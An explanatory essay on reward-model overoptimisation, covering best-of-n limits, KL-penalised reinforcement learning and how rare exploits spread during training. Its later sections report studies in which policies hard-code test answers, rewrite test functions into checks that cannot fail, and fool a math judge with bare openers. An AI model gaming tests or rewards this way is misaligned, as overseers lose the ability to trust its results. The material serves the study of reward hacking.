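# Why a reward model's apparent robustness depends on the optimiser applied to it

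## Reward models, optimisers and overoptimisation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, meant to estimate how highly a person would rate the response or how likely it is to be correct. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and they need far more ratings than people can supply. Some developers generate several responses and show the user only the one with the highest score. Others train the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses more often. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT popularised.

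Both practices depend on the score matching the judgement it replaces. The match is never perfect, so any procedure that favours high scores will also favour the responses that the reward model overrates.

### How a reward model is trained

The training data are comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. A developer samples two responses to a prompt from a language model and asks an annotator to choose the better one. The developer then takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that outputs one score for the whole text. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this layer often reads the model's internal state at the last token, and that developers usually make only one pass over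 the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

A statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under this formula, the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices, by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all pairs. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.2 is informative only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

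Some reward models don't follow this design. A process reward model, for instance, is trained on labels for individual steps of worked solutions, and it scores each step of a solution.

### Why it is reliable mainly on familiar responses

Training constrains a reward model's scores only where there are comparisons. Elsewhere, the model extrapolates from patterns in the training pairs, and those patterns may stop holding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and it will then keep raising the score after extra text has stopped helping.

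Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use tokens to define when a response is unlike the training data. They model which tokens could come next at each point in a text from the preference dataset, and count a response as unsupported if it contains even one token that this model rules out. They regard the reward model's errors on such responses as a primary cause of problems during reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, the developers drew their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset because prompts unlike those in the dataset often made training unstable. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where they thought the reward model might be less reliable than checking answers by rule or running the code.

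Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Those comparisons normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so a good result is little evidence of accuracy on other kinds of responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the responses of a policy optimised against it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that once the score is being optimised, the error that matters is the error on the responses the optimisation selects, not the average error. A reward model that grossly overrates one response in a hundred thousand can have excellent held-out accuracy and still be useless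 against an optimiser that can find such a response.

### Four families of optimiser

An optimiser is any procedure that uses the reward model to get higher-scoring responses. The policy is the language model that produces the responses, and the reference policy is its starting version.

**Best-of-n** takes a prompt, a policy, a reward model and a number n. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so the results for one prompt don't affect the next.

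**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The inputs are a set of prompts, a reward model and a reference policy, and the output is a policy with new weights. Training repeats a cycle: sample responses from the current policy, score them, and change the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. PPO and GRPO are two common algorithms for the weight change. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the new policy π should maximise

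E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π₀ is the reference policy and the average E runs over prompts x and over responses y that π itself produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier one particular response has become. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. With a large β the policy stays close to where it began, and with β at zero only the score counts. The objective has an exact ideal solution, the tilted policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Actual training only approximates it.

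**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** takes a reference policy and a fixed set of response pairs, each with a better and a worse response, and outputs a policy with new weights. Its training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss above with the score replaced by β times the logarithm of the policy's density ratio, a substitution that follows from the formula for the tilted policy. DPO draws no new responses during training and uses no separate reward model, though developers may use a reward model's scores beforehand to decide which response in each pair is better.

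Gradient-based and adversarial search starts with a reward model and some text, and looks for text that scores higher, whether or not any policy would be likely to generate it. An attacker with access to the reward model's weights can compute how the score responds to small changes in the numerical representation of the input, then change that representation in the direction that raises the score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, to optimise short token sequences against two process reward models. The sequence goes at the end of the solution for one model, and between the question and the solution for the other. Without access to the weights, an attacker can still try edits one after another and keep those that raise the score.

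### Overoptimisation

Experiments on reward models distinguish the proxy reward, which the optimiser tries to increase, from the gold reward, which is the score or judgement that the experimenters treat as the truth. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the two rewards usually improve together at first and then diverge.

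*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several names for the same or closely related problems, including reward hacking, reward gaming and specification gaming. "Reward hacking" often refers to the behaviour, such as padding an answer or flattering the user, whereas overoptimisation is a relation between two measured curves. Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy, as Lambert points out, has improved at what the reward model measures, but the measure itself is faulty.

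The proxy reward can rise faster than the gold reward without overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy. The slope is the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so with equal variances the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy. The proxy overstates progress, but harder optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. For the gold reward to fall, either the noise must have a different distribution or the proxy must fail in another way. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a failure like length bias, where optimisation leads the policy to responses for which the old correlation between proxy and gold no longer holds.

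### The gold-reward method

Detecting a downturn with human judges would take a very large number of labels, since the effects can be small and must be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, and used this setup to fit scaling curves for overoptimisation. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, the gold model scores both, and the response with the higher score becomes the preferred one. From 100,000 such comparisons, the experimenters set aside a tenth for testing and use the rest to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimise against a proxy, and can run the gold model on the resulting responses at any point to get the "true" score.

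Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model should be much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited capacity to capture. They use a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. In the original set-up the gold model's labels are always consistent, but human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong.

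Later work has extended the comparison of proxy and gold rewards beyond learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning on scores from written grading rubrics. When a question has a known answer, the answer key can serve as the gold reward in place of a gold model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses answer keys to check the reward for every response the policy produces during training, 25,600 in each run.

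For open-ended preferences, however, the gold model is itself a reward model, which limits what the method can show about people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball, because the annotators rewarded the appearance. A gold model trained on such annotators' choices would tend to reward the appearance too, and an experiment using that model would count this as success.

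They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. The gold and proxy models often share an architecture and similar pretraining, and the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so they may well overrate some of the same responses. An error they share does not appear as a gap between their scores. At high optimisation strength, responses far outside the proxy's training data may also be far outside the gold model's, in which case the gold score is an extrapolation too. Shared errors probably make the method understate overoptimisation relative to human judges, though a gold model could also underrate an unusual response that people would have liked. Dai and colleagues observe that most studies of overoptimisation use this synthetic setup, so the reservation applies to much of the experimental literature.

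### What "this reward model is robust" could mean

The claim that a reward model is robust can be read as a fact about the model alone. A trained reward model is a fixed function, and it overrates the same responses whether or not anyone optimises against it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) comes close to this reading when it calls the gap between proxy and true quality "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent", though it adds that the gap widens with pressure. Ranking reward models by a single accuracy figure assumes something similar. The reading is clearly right in one case: if no possible response scored far above its true quality, no optimiser could do much harm. But Lambert holds that overoptimisation is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model. If so, every such reward model fails at some optimisation strength,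 and the claim, read this way, is false of all of them.

On the other reading, robustness is a property of the reward model, optimiser and policy together. Calling a reward model robust then means that when a particular optimiser runs on a particular policy, up to a particular strength, the gold reward does not fall as the proxy reward rises. If the optimiser, the strength or the policy changes, the claim needs new evidence, even if the reward model's weights stay the same. The argument for this reading is that an error in the reward model does no damage until some procedure finds a response that it affects. Best-of-n can return only a response that the policy produced within n attempts, while gradient-based search can return a string that the policy would almost never write.

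Experiments can help to decide whether robustness belongs to the reward model alone or also depends on the optimiser. They would test several reward models with the same starting policy, changing only the optimiser. If robustness belongs to the model alone, the reward model that holds up best under best-of-n should also hold up best under reinforcement learning, and a low-compute test with one optimiser would be enough. If the ranking changes, or if a reward model passes under one optimiser and fails under another at the same strength, a claim that it is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the optimiser. Strength is hard to match across optimisers because the number of samples in best-of-n and the number of training steps in reinforcement learning have no common unit.

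## Best-of-n sampling: what selection can and cannot reach

Best-of-n is the simplest optimiser to analyse because it only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy. Since the n draws are independent, a short calculation bounds how much selection can raise any response's probability.

### The density-ratio limit

Suppose the reference policy produces a response with probability p. Best-of-n can return that response only if it is among the n samples. The probability of sampling it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. So best-of-n cannot make a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however much the reward model overrates it. The same limit holds for a class of responses, such as all those that flatter the user, if p is the total probability of the class.

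Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then:

P(best-of-n returns y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

Fⁿ is the chance that none of the n draws scores above y. Subtracting (F⁻)ⁿ, the chance that they all score below y, leaves the chance that y is selected. Since F − F⁻ = p, this difference is at most np, which again limits the increase in y's probability to a factor of n. The increase comes close to that limit only for rare responses at the very top of the ranking. With n = 64, a rare response must be in the top 6.4% by score to become any more likely, and the probability of one with a median score falls almost to zero.

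If the reference policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 responses, the probability that 64 samples include it is 1 − 0.99999⁶⁴, or about 0.00064, which is roughly one prompt in 1,560. Best-of-n returns the exploit at most that often, since another response may score higher. Users may see 640 such responses over a million prompts, but the exploit is no more likely on the next prompt, because best-of-n does not update the policy. Reinforcement learning does, so it can make the exploit more likely each time it scores highly.

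### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers often report the strength of best-of-n as a KL divergence, using the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy follows from the distribution of u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. Under best-of-n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the ratio of the two densities. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is 3.17 nats, using natural logarithms.

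The formula is exact only in the limit where every response has vanishing probability and no two scores tie. Real language models sometimes give the same response more than once. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general an upper bound, and that it overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. It is therefore a good approximation when n²δ is far below 1. Long free-form answers probably meet this condition at ordinary values of n, but short factual answers don't. When the researchers asked a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly inaccurate at n of about 20. In their extreme case, a policy with two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

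Because a KL divergence is an average, it can be modest even when a few responses have enormous density ratios. This cannot happen with best-of-n, because the logarithm of its largest possible ratio is log n, less than one nat above the value given by the KL formula. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound on the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and gives more weight to the largest ratios as a parameter called the order increases. As the order goes to infinity, the bound tends to the same ceiling of log n.

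### Why each further gain costs more samples

Suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations above the mean. The chance that one draw exceeds a high score t is roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out a factor that changes slowly. The best of n draws typically sits where about one draw in n would land above it. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives

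t ≈ √(2 log n)

This formula overestimates the best score at moderate n, but it grows at the right rate. It implies that doubling the gain requires raising n to the fourth power.

Exposure to exploits grows much faster. The table sets the expected best score beside the chance that the 1-in-100,000 exploit is among the samples.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Expected best score (standard deviations) | Chance that the exploit is present |
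|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.004% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.064% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 3.04 | 0.51% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 3.80 | 7.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 45% |

Going from 64 samples to 8,192 raises the expected score by about 60% and makes the exploit more than 120 times as likely to appear. The win rate flattens out even sooner. If the same reward model compares the best-of-n response with one fresh draw, best-of-n has drawn n of the n + 1 responses, so its win rate is at most n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove this bound, which is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beyond that, more samples barely improve the win rate, but they keep making the exploit more likely to appear.

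### When more samples make the answers worse

A toy example shows how the gold reward can rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose the reward model is perfect except for one exploit, which it always scores highest but whose gold reward is one standard deviation below average. If the policy writes the exploit once in 1,000 responses, the expected gold reward is 1.51 at n = 10, 2.17 at n = 100 and 0.56 at n = 1,000. If the policy writes it once in 100,000 responses, the fall happens at an n a hundred times larger: the expected gold reward is 3.20 at n = 1,000, 3.39 at n = 10,000 and 0.98 at n = 100,000. A developer who stopped at n = 1,000 would call the reward model broken in the first case and robust in the second, although it makes the same error in both.

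Gao and colleagues observed this rise and fall with their gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward gained through best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b. They chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it as a prediction, with a run up to n = 60,000. Since d² grows roughly as log n, the benefit grows as the square root of log n and the damage as log n itself, so for any positive b the damage eventually wins. Proxy models trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and overoptimised less.

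The fall can come at much smaller n, and on questions with known answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and picked answers with OASST, an openly available reward model. Accuracy rose with n to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% by n = 512. It also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of similar size.

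The density-ratio limit means the exploits can't have been too rare before selection. At N = 512, an exploit with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 can spoil at most about half a per cent of answers. For accuracy to fall by almost 8 points, the wrong answers that displaced right ones must together have made up at least one in 6,600 or so of the policy's ordinary responses, and probably more. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a response to a question about three people's laundry works through numbered steps but makes an ordinary mistake, halving the wrong person's total and arriving at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 responses. On a different question, it ranked a short correct answer in the required format 976th.

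The same policy and reward model did worse on harder material. Accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. I think the last figure reflects more than poor reasoning, since many of those tasks are multiple-choice and random guessing would score higher.

 Some of those answers probably counted as wrong because of their format.

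### Reward error, coverage and the best choice of n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how large n should be when the reward model is imperfect. It measures the reward model by its mean squared error, ε², on responses from the reference policy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under that policy, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average absolute error is at most √(nε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, a typical error is 0.01. The bound on the average error is then 0.08 at n = 64 and 0.91, nearly the whole scale, at n = 8,192.

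Too few samples also do harm, because a good response may not be among them. How many it takes depends on coverage, which compares the reference policy with some better policy that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times likelier that policy makes them than the reference policy does. A large C means that the reference policy seldom writes what the better policy writes. The regret is the true reward that best-of-n loses relative to the better policy. For rewards between 0 and R, once n is large enough relative to C, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

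regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(nε²)

More samples shrink the first term and enlarge the second. If we ignore R and logarithms, the best n is about (C/ε)^(2/3). At that n, the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible algorithm achieves a regret proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these regrets are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The researchers also construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows as √(nε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the upper bound isn't simply too pessimistic. In these cases the reward model overrates responses that the reference policy rarely produces. A small average error on ordinary responses therefore can't rule out failure at large n, although not every imperfect reward model fails. With independent, normally distributed noise, for example, the expected gold reward keeps rising as n grows.

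Plain best-of-n does nearly as well as any algorithm can when coverage is uniform, meaning that no response is more than a moderate number of times likelier under the better policy than under the reference policy. Questions with right and wrong answers fit this condition if the better policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy is right one time in five, this restriction makes every correct answer five times likelier, and a few dozen samples are about enough. In theory, then, other algorithms can improve little on best-of-n with a well-chosen n for GSM8K, but a developer who doesn't know which n performs best can still choose one that performs much worse.

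### Softened and pessimistic selection

One remedy is to choose less greedily. In soft best-of-n, the procedure draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its score. With β close to zero this is plain best-of-n, and with a very large β it is close to taking any of the n at random. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for scores between 0 and R

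KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−R/β)) )

The fraction inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio. Even if one response scores R and all the others score 0, the procedure picks it only with probability 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/β)). With R/β = 3, the density ratio is at most 15.5 at n = 64, instead of 64, and it never exceeds e³, about 20, for any n. The probability of the 1-in-100,000 exploit therefore stays below about 1 in 5,000 however many samples the developer draws. The same limit applies to excellent but rare responses, so softening lowers quality when the reward model is accurate.

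Aminian and colleagues also compare regret. Their bound for plain best-of-n stays finite as n grows, unlike that of Huang and colleagues, but it depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, however improbable. The bound for the softened version uses an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and adds a penalty for choosing less greedily. The softened bound is lower under some conditions, though a lower upper bound doesn't prove a better result. They also ran an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from AttaQ, a safety-testing dataset, and a language model served as the judge of true quality. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the loss.

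Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It weights each response by its score above a threshold, divided by β, and gives zero weight to anything below the threshold. Because the weight grows in a straight line and not exponentially, the density ratio is at most about R/β. The developer can then set β according to how far to trust the reward model, and n according to the computing budget. They tested both rules with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and a budget of 8,192 samples, choosing the best β for each case. These are the changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to the policy without selection:

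| Reward model | Parameters | Plain best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

Pessimism substantially improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the strongest two. Across all the tasks, many of the differences between the two rules were not statistically significant.

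Yu and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that work, consider the rule too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses alike. Their alternative, "caution", lowers the scores of individual responses. They train a small network on the policy's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward before selecting a response. On GSM8K, this gave 81.1% accuracy at N = 512, against 71.5% for the reward model alone, though this was still 1.5 points below caution's peak.

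The reason caution works is less clear. Choosing by the penalty alone reached 80.3% on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard it beat combining the penalty with the reward score. In the laundry example, the response that the penalty demoted also did not follow the required answer format. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting conventional, well-formatted answers rather than from detecting the reward model's errors. The method also probably misses exploits that the policy writes often, because they will be in the network's training data and so receive a low penalty.

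### What a good best-of-n curve certifies

Suppose a developer runs best-of-n up to n = 512 and the gold reward never falls. If the policy wrote an exploit once in 1,000 responses and the reward model always ranked it first, best-of-512 would have selected it on over 40% of prompts, and the developer would almost certainly have noticed. If the exploit's base probability were 1 in 100,000, best-of-512 would have selected it on about five prompts in a test of 1,000, too few to visibly change the gold reward curve.

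A good curve is evidence that harmful exploits are rare, up to the n tested, among the responses this policy already gives to prompts like those in the test. This is the relevant evidence for a developer who will deploy the same policy with best-of-n at 512 samples or fewer. The density-ratio limit can extend it to other optimisers only where their density ratios are known to be similarly small. The curve gives almost no information about responses the policy would need millions of attempts to produce.

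## Reinforcement learning: how a rare exploit becomes common

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, but this limit does not apply to reinforcement learning, which keeps updating the policy. Given enough steps, training can turn a response that the policy almost never wrote into its usual one.

### One update

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, makes an update in four steps:

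1. Sample a group of responses, often 16, to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Change the weights to raise the log-probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage.

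PPO differs mainly in the third step, where it uses the expected score predicted by a second trained network instead of the group mean.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives GRPO's advantage when the reward is either 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the responses earn the reward, each of these has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). With one success in a group of 16, the success gets +3.87 and the 15 failures get −0.26 each. With 15 successes, each gets only +0.26. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, and because the calculation uses only the score, it reinforces a lone exploit as much as a lone correct answer.

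3.87, or √15, is also the largest advantage possible in a group of 16, whatever the scale of the scores. A response that scores 100 points above 15 equally scored responses gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 point above them. An exploit's growth under GRPO therefore depends more on whether the reward model overrates it on many prompts than on whether it overrates it enormously on one.

### Why the increases compound

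Suppose the policy writes the exploit with probability p and an ordinary, lower-scoring response otherwise. A plain policy-gradient update raises the exploit's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p), because training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the average increase proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead. Under either rule, while p is small, each rise in p makes the next rise larger.

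Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 100,000 on every prompt, and a training run samples 4,096 responses per step. The exploit first appears after about 24 steps on average, when its log-odds are about −11.5. If each later step adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the exploit's probability passes one half about 115 steps later, roughly 140 steps into the run.

| Steps after first appearance | Probability of the exploit | Exploits expected in 4,096 responses |
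|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.04 |
| 46 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 69 | 1% | 40 |
| 93 | 10% | 400 |
| 115 | 50% | 2,050 |
| 137 | 90% | 3,690 |

A developer who read 20 responses from each step would probably not see the exploit in the first 46 steps after its discovery. Best-of-n would need about 69,000 samples per prompt to return the same exploit half the time, but after training a single sample is enough.

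The example is idealised because a constant gain of 0.1 assumes that every step after the first appearance reinforces the exploit, but the second appearance is on average another 22 steps away. If the log-odds rose by 0.1 only in steps that sampled at least one exploit, the exploit's probability would take about 350 steps to reach one half, and nearly half of those steps would pass before the tenth one that sampled an exploit. The size of real updates also varies with the learning rate and the other responses in the group. Because the timing depends heavily on a few early samples, two runs with identical settings can reach one half at very different times.

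The KL penalty is meant to limit this growth but is too weak at common settings. Mroueh analyses GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, assuming that each round of training finds the exact best policy. Under this assumption, the log-odds of earning the reward exceed their value under the reference policy by at least about 2/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the exploit is the only response that earns the reward, any β below about 0.17 lets its probability rise from 1 in 100,000 to more than one half. Two of the experiments below used a β of 0.001.

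The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses to a prompt by the same factor, so a rare exploit that earns the same reward as a correct answer should stay rare. If the policy starts with 10,000 correct answers for every exploit, it ends with the same ratio. A learned reward model that scores the exploit above a correct answer shifts the ratio towards the exploit. Gradient training can also change the ratio, because a weight change made for one prompt alters the responses to others.

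### Spread between prompts

A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes an exploit more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on similar ones. The exploit may start on problems the policy can't solve, where there are no correct answers to reward instead, and then replace correct answers on other problems.

The largest collection of evidence on this comes from programming. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs under 33 training recipes, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and problems from the practice site LeetCode. The rewards came from tests rather than a learned reward model. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full set of tests or a weaker check, which the researchers had left as a loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the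 policy could pass the weaker check by writing that function itself. In the others, the weaker check used only the examples printed in the problem, so a program could pass by hard-coding their answers.

In the second set-up, many of the early programs that passed only the printed examples were ordinary failed attempts. Far fewer were clearly hard-coded, yet hard-coding came to dominate. A likely reason is that hard-coding works on every problem, whereas a wrong algorithm that happens to fit the examples works only on the problem it was written for.

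Deng and colleagues also fitted a model of how reinforcing an exploit on one prompt changes its probability on the others, and ranked the prompts by this effect. The top-ranked prompt was a problem about counting the ways to colour a grid. In the example they print, the program returns fixed numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Their retraining experiments changed the order of the prompts but did not remove individual ones, so they estimated each prompt's influence rather than measuring it directly.

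### Sampling from a policy that has already moved

Reinforcement learning samples each batch from the policy produced by earlier updates. Suppose an exploit has two parts, and the policy writes the first part once in 100,000 responses and adds the second part once in 100,000 of those. Best-of-n would need about ten billion samples to find the whole exploit. But if the first part raises the score by itself, reinforcement learning can make it common. At 4,096 samples a step, the second part then takes about 24 more steps to appear.

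In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw a policy switch from one exploit to another during training. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The reward again came from running tests, and the policy had write access to the test function, though the prompt never suggested using it. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests still made real checks, which the policy's own programs failed. The policy then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, with little success. It then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This second exploit dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared with both models in all five random seeds.

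The models seem to have returned to the exploit because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never went back to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, lower limits made the successful exploit take over sooner in both models. This fits how advantages are calculated, since an exploit gains little in a group where most responses already earn the reward. Someone auditing the starting policy would have found many attempts to rewrite the tests, nearly all unsuccessful, and could easily have concluded that the loophole was harmless.

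### Predicting when the exploit takes over

Deng and colleagues found that how often a starting policy writes an exploit does not reliably predict how soon the exploit becomes common in training. They measured the "onset" of each run, defined as the first step at which at least half the sampled responses are exploits. A policy with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes, and repeated runs of the same recipe varied too.

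Three parts of the recipe mattered:

- **Number of responses per prompt.** Raising this from the default of 16 could bring onset forward, presumably because a larger sample finds a rare exploit sooner. Part of the effect may be a matter of units, since onset is counted in steps and a step with 64 responses per prompt uses four times as many samples.
- **Learning rate.** Changing it shifted the onset substantially with everything else fixed. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, it is likely that no run of the 4-billion-parameter model reached onset at all.
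- **Order of prompts.** Starting with the easiest problems, a common choice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with any exploit that has turned up.

They built a simulator, also called SimHack, to forecast onset before a run begins. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and anything else. It draws simulated responses from these, then shifts the probabilities for all prompts by amounts fitted to real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, then used it to forecast onset under eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. The only data it needed from the larger model were samples taken before training.

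The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%, which shows how much chance affects the timing. Both averages are slightly low because they include the low-learning-rate recipe, for which both methods have an error of exactly zero. This is probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the scoring rule uses the last step as both the forecast and the outcome. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

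The simulator also ranked the recipes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the forecast and actual rankings. The researchers used it to choose four new prompt orders, then trained with them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher.

These forecasts cover a known loophole under new training recipes. They need earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that labels each response as an exploit or not. The full tests help supply these labels when the reward is based on tests. For a learned reward model that scores open-ended writing, nobody has a list of exploits in advance, so a developer would first need gold judgements to recognise them. Amplification works the same way for both kinds of reward because the update uses only the score, but the rates Deng and colleagues measured may not carry over.

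### Flaws that training exposed in mathematics judges

In several experiments on mathematics problems with known answers, a learned judge did well on a fixed set of responses and then failed when a policy trained against it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered such a flaw when a training run collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that read the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge marked them correct.

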